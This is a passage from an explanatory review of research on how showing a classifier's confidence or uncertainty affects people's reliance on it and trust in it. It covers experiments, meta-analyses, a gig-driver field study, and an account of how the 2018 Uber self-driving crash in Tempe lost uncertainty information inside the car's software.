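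### Overreliance and the format of the warning

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found no reduction in overreliance when doubtful labels carried a warning. Its 50 participants, who had no training in skin cancer diagnosis, judged whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. They gave an answer, saw the AI's label and then gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. The table covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's label was wrong.

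| What the person saw | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Label only | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Label and raw confidence | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Label and calibrated confidence, as a percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Label and calibrated confidence, as a frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

With so few cases, the differences could easily be due to chance, and a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The AI made only three mistakes, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. Displaying the 94% score accurately would not have warned people about the first mistake.

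The frequency format had one advantage, though, as the only format with which people were more likely to switch when the model was more confident. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, people were told that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, of which 51 really would be. This wording oddly applies the 72% twice. A confidence of 90% becomes 90 and then 81, while 60% becomes 60 and then 36. The last number therefore exaggerates the gap between confident and doubtful cases, which may explain the result as well as a general preference for frequencies over percentages would.

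People may follow a confidence rating even when it is nearly worthless. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted advice that was right on half of them. Participants answered first, then saw the advice with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 20 points when high confidence accompanied right advice or low confidence accompanied wrong advice, but by only 2 points when the confidence was misleading. On the paper's measures, misleading confidence made people about three times as prone to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and almost twelve times as prone to reject right advice.

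Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of confidence "calibrated", but even a calibrated classifier makes some confident mistakes. The results therefore show how much a confidence rating helps when it matches the correctness of the advice and how much is lost when it doesn't. The experiment had no group without confidence ratings, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them. Of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the rating matched the correctness of the advice on only eight, about as many as expected by chance.

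In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI with no, moderate or high detail about uncertainty. They conclude that moderate detail best supports appropriate reliance. The evidence that moderate detail is better than high detail is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because both levels improved participants' understanding of the AI and reduced mental effort, the two factors that the researchers linked to appropriate reliance. High detail didn't make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency had no significant link to reliance. The researchers randomly assigned the level of detail, but not people's understanding or effort, so it is also uncertain whether these two factors caused the better reliance.

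Other results from medicine suggest that showing uncertainty may have little effect on trained users. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses at 7.82 on average when the AI showed high confidence and 7.69 when it showed uncertainty. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a step meant to help physicians judge how far to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses, and found no difference in their accuracy. Physicians who went through this step still thought the AI was about 30% more accurate than it was.

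Longer lists also take effort to read. On hard but unaltered photographs, Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time with sets of about eight labels and 53% with about 50. When people with sets gave a wrong answer, the right one was often in the set. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, conformal sets clearly saved time only on the name-sorting task. Someone in a hurry may therefore do better with one label and a warning than with a long list, though neither experiment tested people under a time limit. More time may help people resist bad advice. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which slowing people down, for example by delaying the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance.

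### Whether the person knows something the model doesn't

A warning is meant to make people rely less on the classifier, which helps only if they have something better to rely on. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people working without the model's help did worse on the items for which the model gave large prediction sets. Set size was therefore a fair guide to which items people found hard, but this meant that the warnings came when people had the least to contribute.

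People's knowledge can be most useful when the model is confidently wrong. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the AI called one cancer harmless with 94% confidence, but 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer before they saw the AI's answer. Overall, those participants were far less accurate than the AI (53% compared with 80%), partly because they called so many harmless moles cancer. Their accuracy rose to 67% after they saw the AI's labels. They could have corrected the AI's mistake on this photograph, but its 94% confidence score gave them a reason to accept its answer.

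Experts working with AI systems can answer more accurately than either would alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in nine teams with AI teammates. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always choosing the right system of the two on each question would have given 77.6%.

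The confidence scores contributed little to this success. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what led teams to revise their answers. Scores were the reason in only 2.2% of cases, and following them led to the right answer 52.3% of the time. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. Different people built the systems, so their scores weren't directly comparable.

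Teams paid far more attention to whether the two systems agreed. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when both systems gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when they disagreed. Disagreement between the systems therefore served as a warning, much as disagreement between copies of a network can. Like copies of a network, the systems sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and teams were then more likely to give up a right one. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped or hurt teams' decisions.

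People can also use reasons they can check. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, people who saw an explanation written by the language model got 72.5% right, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than people who saw only the label. Readers can look for mistakes in an argument in a way they can't with a bare probability. The benefit didn't extend to the visual puzzles, where people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes with written explanations than with any other form of help.

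### When exaggerated confidence helps

If people ignore good advice too often, overstating the adviser's confidence can make them more accurate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four two-answer tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and could then move their marker. In an earlier round, when the AI's confidence was not overstated, people had moved their marker only about half the time.

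The researchers used those earlier responses to find the exaggeration that should work best. They changed the stated confidence with the formula

log-odds shown = α × honest log-odds + β

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and p is the confidence in the recommended answer. If α and β are both 1, an honest 60% becomes 80%, and no answer ever appears with less than 73% confidence. The recommended answer stays the same.

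They then recruited 50 people per task and showed each person either honest or exaggerated confidence levels. Exaggerated confidence improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the experiment with British participants, the advantage was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

The formula for someone who switches at a constant rate helps explain why. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and people alone on 64%, so raising the switching rate by 10 percentage points adds about 2.6 points of accuracy. For sarcasm, the figures were 78% and 73%, so the same increase adds about half a point. If the advice were worse than the person's own judgment, exaggerating its confidence would lower accuracy. Exaggerated confidence also hides the doubtful cases, so a person who could have corrected some of them no longer knows which ones to check.

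Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method isn't suitable for practical use and can mislead people. The participants also never learned which answers were right. With feedback, they might have noticed the exaggeration and discounted it.

### Learning from feedback

People can quickly learn to correct for misleading confidence, at least under ideal conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback. They were split into four groups, and the AI was right half the time in each.

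| How the AI stated its confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a simple model. A person turns the stated confidence into a belief about whether the AI is right:

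log-odds of the belief = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each answer, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their belief and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the gap. Suppose an overconfident AI says it is 90% confident, the person believes it has an 85% chance of being right, and it is wrong. The gap is −0.85, and with the learning rate of 0.46 that Li and Steyvers estimated for such errors, b falls by about 0.39.

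On average, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group. An answer with 50% confidence has log-odds of zero, so people's belief in it depends only on b. They treated such an answer as about 65% likely to be right at the start and about 13% likely by the end.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people got at most 60% right in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, that 44% had a w of almost zero, so they had stopped using the confidence without learning to reverse it. Ignoring a signal that seems unreliable is reasonable, but a user who does this with a real system would also ignore its accurate warnings.

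The experiment made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone, and few real classifiers have scores that informative. Feedback was also immediate and covered every case. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent, which is common in deployment. If a doctor accepts the label "harmless" and sends a patient home, the doctor may not find out for years, if ever, that the label was wrong. If the label is "cancer", a biopsy soon shows whether it was right. The doctor therefore learns much more about false alarms than about missed cancers.

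A rough calculation suggests that users could take a long time to notice that a classifier is overconfident. Suppose the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. A user needs to see about 20 outcomes at that confidence level to be reasonably sure that something is wrong. If a fifth of all cases are labeled with 90% confidence and the user learns the outcome of one case in ten, that takes about 1,000 cases. A new version of the classifier could be released before then, and the user would have to start again.

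Some of the other experiments fit the idea that feedback helps people use stated uncertainty. Conformal sets helped participants in Cresswell and colleagues' study, who got 20 practice items and saw the right answer after every response. Cao and colleagues gave no feedback, and their displays didn't reduce overreliance. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. In the trivia games, where players could see how their AI teammates performed, teams got better at picking the right system when the two disagreed, from 27% of the time to 75%.

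Training could replace some of the missing feedback. Li and Steyvers' participants typically finished in about nine minutes, so a hospital could have new users work through 50 old cases with known outcomes before they use a classifier on patients. The cases would have to resemble current ones, and users would need to repeat the training when the classifier changed. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of such training last.

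### Ambiguous inputs or merely hard ones

None of these experiments separates ambiguous inputs from inputs that are merely hard. The puzzles and LSAT questions each have one right answer, which a careful person can work out. Zhang and colleagues defined a hard photograph by the model's errors, not by disagreement between people. People often disagree about emotions, but Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task kept only comments with a single emotion label, which probably removed many of the most ambiguous ones.

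Vodrahalli and colleagues unintentionally came closest to testing how stated uncertainty on ambiguous inputs affects people's decisions. Their "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers, so its unmodified confidence reflected how far those people agreed. In the first round, people's accuracy at detecting sarcasm rose from 72.7% to 76.1% after they saw this advice. This suggests that a summary of other people's opinions can help, but the researchers didn't report separate results for the comments that had divided people. They also scored every answer against one correct label.

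A suitable experiment would use inputs that many people have already labelled. Some would be clear, some hard but with a label that careful viewers agree on, and some ambiguous. Participants would see either the label alone or the label with the share of labellers who chose it, and the researchers would report results separately for each kind of input.

The experiment would also need a better measure than the share of correct labels. If 60% of people label a photograph "cat" and 40% label it "dog", someone who must choose between the two should choose "cat" whether they see "cat, 60%" or only "cat".

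The warning becomes useful when participants can do something other than pick a label. For example, the vet treating the animal from behind the hedge can act on a warning only if there is a drug that is safe for both cats and dogs. An experiment that offered only a cat drug and a dog drug would show no benefit from the warning.

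## How stated uncertainty affects people's trust

The fourth premise is that stated uncertainty moves people's trust towards the level the classifier warrants. This is easy to confuse with the simpler claim that showing uncertainty makes people trust a system more. Suppose hospital staff rate their trust in two labelling tools from 1 to 7, and one tool is right 95% of the time and the other 75%. The table gives invented ratings for three displays.

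| What the staff see | Trust in the better tool | Trust in the worse tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Labels and a general notice that no tool is perfect | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Labels with accurate confidence scores | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The notice raises trust in both tools equally, so staff still trust them almost equally. The confidence scores lower average trust, but staff then trust the better tool 1.4 points more than the other, which better matches the difference in accuracy. A researcher who tested only the better tool would see trust rise by 0.5 with the notice and by 0.1 with the scores, and would probably recommend the notice. This is why Miller wants experiments on trust to vary the model's quality.

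### How researchers measure trust

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. Harris, Capiola and colleagues used two in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. The first has 15 statements about how well a model performs, whether it serves its purpose and how clear its workings are. The second measures willingness to delegate, for example by asking whether people would let the model act on its decisions unmonitored. Other researchers ask for a single rating after every prediction, let people bet on whether an answer is right, or record who keeps using a system.

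Each measure can change for reasons other than trust.

| Measure | Example | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Agreeing that the tool is reliable | A polished display |
| Willingness to delegate | Letting the tool act unmonitored | How much the task matters |
| Bet | Staking up to 10 cents on an answer | A taste for gambling |
| Switching | Dropping one's own answer for the tool's | Doubt about one's own ability |
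| Continued use | Opening the tool again the next day | Having no alternative |

Many experiments on AI advice measure trust only by how often people switch to the model's answer or agree with it. Papantonis and Belle (2023) object in *Why not both?* that both measures capture reliance rather than trust. Agreement may not even show reliance, since a person can reach the same answer without considering the model. By this standard, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's finding that confidence scores help people judge when to trust a model is mainly evidence about reliance.

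In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, people adopted AI recommendations more often when uncertainty was high, but trusted them less. This may be because people both need advice more and doubt it more when a decision is hard. *Interacting with fallible AI* argues for measuring distrust separately from trust, since some distrust may be useful when a system makes mistakes. A doctor might value a tool and still want to check it, and a single scale from distrust to trust can't record both attitudes.

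### Does showing uncertainty raise trust?

Most of the evidence is about trust in human sources, such as scientists and health authorities. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared a message with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect.

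Many of the comparisons were flawed. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), the supposedly certain message in 18 of the studies contained hedges such as "about" or "maybe". Those hedges would make the certain and uncertain messages more alike and could hide a real effect. But when Dries and colleagues analyzed only the seven studies without major flaws, they still found no overall effect.

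The effect on trust may depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement slightly worsened attitudes (d = −0.12). Here d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average reader who learned of the disagreement was less favourable than about 55% of the readers who didn't.

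This is directly relevant to a display such as "60 of 100 people chose cat, 30 dog and 10 fox", because it reports a disagreement. However, "attitudes" here means opinions of the subject, such as a vaccine or a technology, and disagreement had no significant effect on credibility. In the closest parallel, a user who learns that readers disagreed about a comment becomes less willing to support its removal, but may think no worse of the classifier.

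Developers may lose less trust by presenting the same votes differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which sources seemed less credible when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the link was uncertain. A developer could therefore write "This picture is unclear: 60% cat" instead of listing the votes. That wording suits a blurred photograph, but it would mislead a moderator about a comment that two groups of readers confidently interpret in opposite ways.

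Numerical statements of uncertainty seem safer than vague warnings, though reviews disagree about whether they are harmless. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found only positive or null effects for error ranges and probabilities, and no positive effects for disagreement. The meta-analysis by Guo, Liu and Chen found that uncertainty about measurements and methods, which is often expressed as a numerical range, slightly worsened attitudes (d = −0.15), but that estimate is based on only three results.

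People can trust a statement less without trusting its source less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people, some of whom saw Covid-19 statistics with a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* pooled four experiments and found that stating uncertainty made the numbers seem less reliable (d = −0.34), with a smaller drop when the uncertainty was a numerical range (−0.15). The same pattern would be good for a classifier, because users should trust the label "cat, 55%" less than "cat, 99%" without losing trust in the classifier over one uncertain label.

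### What carries over to machines

People may give a person credit for admitting doubt that they wouldn't give software. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent. A classifier has no honesty of its own, so its users might notice only that it seems less competent. They might also attribute the honesty to the developer, which would raise their trust in the developer more than in the classifier.

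The experiments with human sources also mostly measured trust right after people read one message. A classifier's users may see hundreds of labels, and they can use the warnings on some to judge the rest. In the earlier comparison of three classifiers, for example, B's warnings give users a reason to trust its unflagged labels more, an effect that a single hedged message about a vaccine can't have.

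The influence of prior beliefs probably carries over to classifiers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that stating uncertainty would lower trust more when the evidence supports what people already believe. A moderator who is sure that a comment is abusive may likewise trust a filter less if it reports "abusive, 60%", even if readers split 60 to 40 on the comment.

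When a label comes without a confidence score, people infer confidence from other cues. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people watched an agent name the emotion on a face and judged the agent more confident when it answered faster. Most classifiers label an ambiguous face as quickly as a clear one. If users also judge classifiers by speed, they will assume a label given without a score is confident, even when the face is ambiguous.

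Direct evidence on machines is mixed. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) gave 240 people AI predictions of health insurance costs. Some participants learned of uncertainty from randomness in the data, and others learned of uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge. Both kinds reduced reliance compared with a plain prediction, yet people found the system slightly more useful and satisfying. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) describes an experiment with the same task and number of people, in which high uncertainty lowered trust and low uncertainty raised it relative to a plain prediction. The effect on trust therefore depends on how much uncertainty people see.

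People relied on the model less when its uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. If the same happened with classifiers, people would react more strongly to warnings about ambiguous inputs than to warnings about unfamiliar ones, even though they are more likely to be able to help with the unfamiliar ones. But the experiment involved predicting an amount of money, so it can't show how people would react to a warning about an ambiguous photograph.

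An experiment with ambiguous photographs gives little support to the idea that confidence scores improve trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports that Barbosa and colleagues (2022) tested whether class probabilities helped people decide how far to trust a model that labelled animals. The probabilities did not significantly help, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart, and sometimes made people more sceptical.

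### Does showing uncertainty match trust to performance?

More accurate probabilities don't necessarily change how much people say they trust a model. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed 150 people 20 forecasts each of the probability of rain. People said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, found out whether it had rained and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but trust ratings did not change significantly. The same happened when 175 people judged loan applications, where calibration cut the error from 0.064 to 0.006. People did give the lowest ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

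Participants had little chance of noticing the improvement in the rain forecasts. Even if a model of this accuracy were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would typically make the share of rainy days among 20 forecasts differ from the average forecast probability by about 8 percentage points, almost as much as the error that calibration removed. Someone who used the model every day for a year might notice the difference, but the experiment couldn't test this.

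Nizri and colleagues also tried correcting for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the perceived probability as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the size of the distortion. With the value used in the experiment, 0.71, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The correction reverses this by making high probabilities higher and low ones lower before people see them. By the approximate formula that the researchers used, a calibrated 80% appears as about 94%.

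In both tasks, people's actions followed the calibrated forecasts more closely with the correction than without it, but their trust ratings still didn't change. The researchers suggest that the closer match reveals greater trust, but people may simply have understood the numbers differently. The correction can also mislead anyone who takes the numbers literally, because it rains on only about 80% of the days with a stated 94% chance of rain. Every group saw probabilities, so the experiment can't show how trust would differ if people saw only "rain" or "no rain".

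People do adjust their trust when the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is easier to see. In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant used several image classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most cases, people rated the classifiers with low accuracy and high confidence as less trustworthy and trusted them less. They also performed worse with these classifiers and took longer to decide. The effect of accuracy depended on the stated confidence, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain the lower trust. People seem to trust an inaccurate classifier more when its stated confidence is low than when it is high.

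People can also trust a classifier more when it is better at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, even if its labels are no more accurate. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. Each displayed a request for help when its confidence was low. One took its confidence from the softmax scores, and the other from a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right. In the first round of the experiment, people rated their trust in the classifier with the separate network about 34% higher.

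The second classifier deserved more trust, as B did compared with C, because it was better at flagging the inputs it needed help with. It is impossible to say whether it deserved 34% more, since no formula converts the quality of flags into points on a trust scale. Each round had only eight participants, all recruited by the researchers at their own laboratory. The researchers also chose sharp pictures of single objects, so the result may not hold for ambiguous pictures.

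People can also feel that they understand a model better while correcting fewer of its mistakes. Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to monitor a classifier of cats and dogs that marked all its errors with a yellow border, which meant low confidence. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, and the rest saw errors on other animals, such as squirrels, which the model had not learned to label. The second group rated the model's workings as clearer and decided faster, but corrected fewer errors. The groups did not differ in how they rated its performance or in how willing they were to rely on it. The difference in clarity ratings was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested four such ratings, so it could be due to chance.

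### Trust after confident errors

A few confident errors can lower trust for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game of 60 questions. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

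In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right. People soon learned to bet more. After ten ordinary questions, another group saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence. They then bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. People therefore kept trusting the AI despite frequent errors when its confidence in them was low, but trusted it less after a few errors with high confidence.

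The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
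| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

People who saw five errors eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet less. Some of this caution was reasonable. By the end of the game, the AI had typically given each of them about 14 right answers and five wrong ones with more than 70% confidence. Someone who weighted these equally would expect the next such answer to be right about 74% of the time. In the control group, every answer with that much confidence was right.

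Real classifiers make some confident errors even when they are calibrated. If a classifier gives 50 labels with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of making at least one error. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets in the experiment, so an occasional one may do little harm. Several close together could lower trust in a classifier even if its confidence scores are accurate.

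Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and 0.53 cents on the other. This is an argument for expressing doubt on ambiguous inputs in particular. If a classifier confidently mislabels several blurred photographs, its users may start to distrust its labels on clear ones too, even though those labels are reliable. The experiment didn't include ambiguous inputs, so this is a prediction.

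Showing too little confidence can also reduce trust and earnings. Another group in the first experiment saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for the control group. A developer who attaches a warning to every label to protect trust could therefore lose almost as much of the classifier's benefit as confident errors would.

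Research on human sources also suggests that people lose less trust after bad news if the source expressed uncertainty earlier. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a Covid-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had stated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had included uncertainty. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a similar effect in an experiment where 800 people read a health authority's statement about vaccine safety.

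### A field study with gig drivers

Trust during real use can depend more on results than on how a tool presents uncertainty. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The tool forecast amounts of money rather than labels, but the drivers used it for real decisions over seven days. Each driver saw one of four displays, two of which included a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. One of those two also used hedged wording about what "a driver" would earn on average.

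The table gives trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns are estimates from the researchers' statistical models for drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted. The last column gives the share of days after which drivers intended to use the tool at least as much the next day and completed that day's survey.

| Display | Trust before use | Trust during use | Trust at the end | Continued use |
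|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Weekly estimate with a range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

Ranges without hedged wording raised trust before the drivers had used the tool, so this first increase can't have reflected its performance. By the end, trust didn't differ significantly between the displays. Drivers who saw ranges with hedged wording reported the lowest trust during use, yet they were significantly more likely to keep using the tool than drivers who saw only a weekly estimate. A company might therefore choose the hedged wording if it judged the displays by continued use, but would reject it if it went by ratings.

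These comparisons are tentative because each display had only about 13 drivers, and 18 of the 51 dropped out before the end. If the least satisfied drivers left, the later ratings make some displays look better than they were. Perceived earnings had a clearer effect. Among drivers with the same level of trust, those who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted were more likely to keep using it (about 63%, compared with 41%).

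Even a sound range can reduce trust if users don't believe it. One driver lost trust in the tool largely because he found it hard to imagine that anyone could earn as little as its low estimates, although about one in ten of the past earnings used to calculate each one had been even lower.

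## Harm when a deployed system's uncertainty is hidden or lost

In experiments on decisions and trust, researchers choose which uncertainty to show participants and show it to them directly. In a deployed system, the uncertainty may have to pass through other software, a display and several people before it reaches whoever acts, and it can get lost on the way. Uncertainty is suppressed when a system or its makers had it, or could have had it, but it did not reach the person or program that acted.

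After an accident, it is easy to assume that the missing information caused it. Four questions help to check this:

1. Was the input ambiguous?
2. Did the system or its makers have information about the uncertainty, or could they have had it?
3. Did this information fail to reach whoever acted?
4. Would it have changed what they did, and for the better?

If people would have agreed on the label, the fault lies in the classifier rather than the input, and better training or design might remove it. If information about the uncertainty existed but didn't reach the decision-maker, the uncertainty was suppressed, but the decision might have been the same anyway. The fourth question, whether the decision would have changed, therefore connects suppression to harm. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can replay an event with only one thing changed.

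### Inside the machine: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

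The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle would keep driving along its lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

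Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose an object is 6 metres to the side of the car's lane and, one second later, is 4.6 metres from it. The two positions show that the object is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in a little over three seconds. Without the first position, the software has no evidence that the object is moving.

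This happened repeatedly in Tempe, as the car's own data show.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
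| 2.6 | Bicyclist | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicyclist | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicyclist | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicyclist | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The car slowed from about 45 to 43 mph before it detected the emergency, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

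Even after the software detected the emergency, it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if a deceleration of up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

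A rough calculation from the recorded speeds and distances shows how much easier it would have been to stop earlier. It assumes constant braking and ignores the brief time the brakes take to build up force.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the point of impact | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, less than half of the permitted braking would have been enough, but by 1.2 seconds the car needed to brake harder than its software allowed. Uncertainty information was therefore most useful while the labels were still changing, when the car could have braked gently.

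The woman was probably not an ambiguous input. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that the streetlights were bright enough for an attentive driver to see her. People might have disagreed about whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a bicyclist, but they would have slowed down for either. The uncertainty came from the software, which was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally seeing people do this.

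The software kept changing its label for the same object, which was a sign that something was wrong. The part that planned the car's movements used only the latest label, so that sign was lost. But passing on accurate probabilities for the labels might not have helped. The software predicted that a vehicle would continue along the next lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Neither prediction put the woman in front of the car, so even if the software had reported a 50% chance of each label, a planner that weighed the predictions by their probabilities would still have had no reason to brake.

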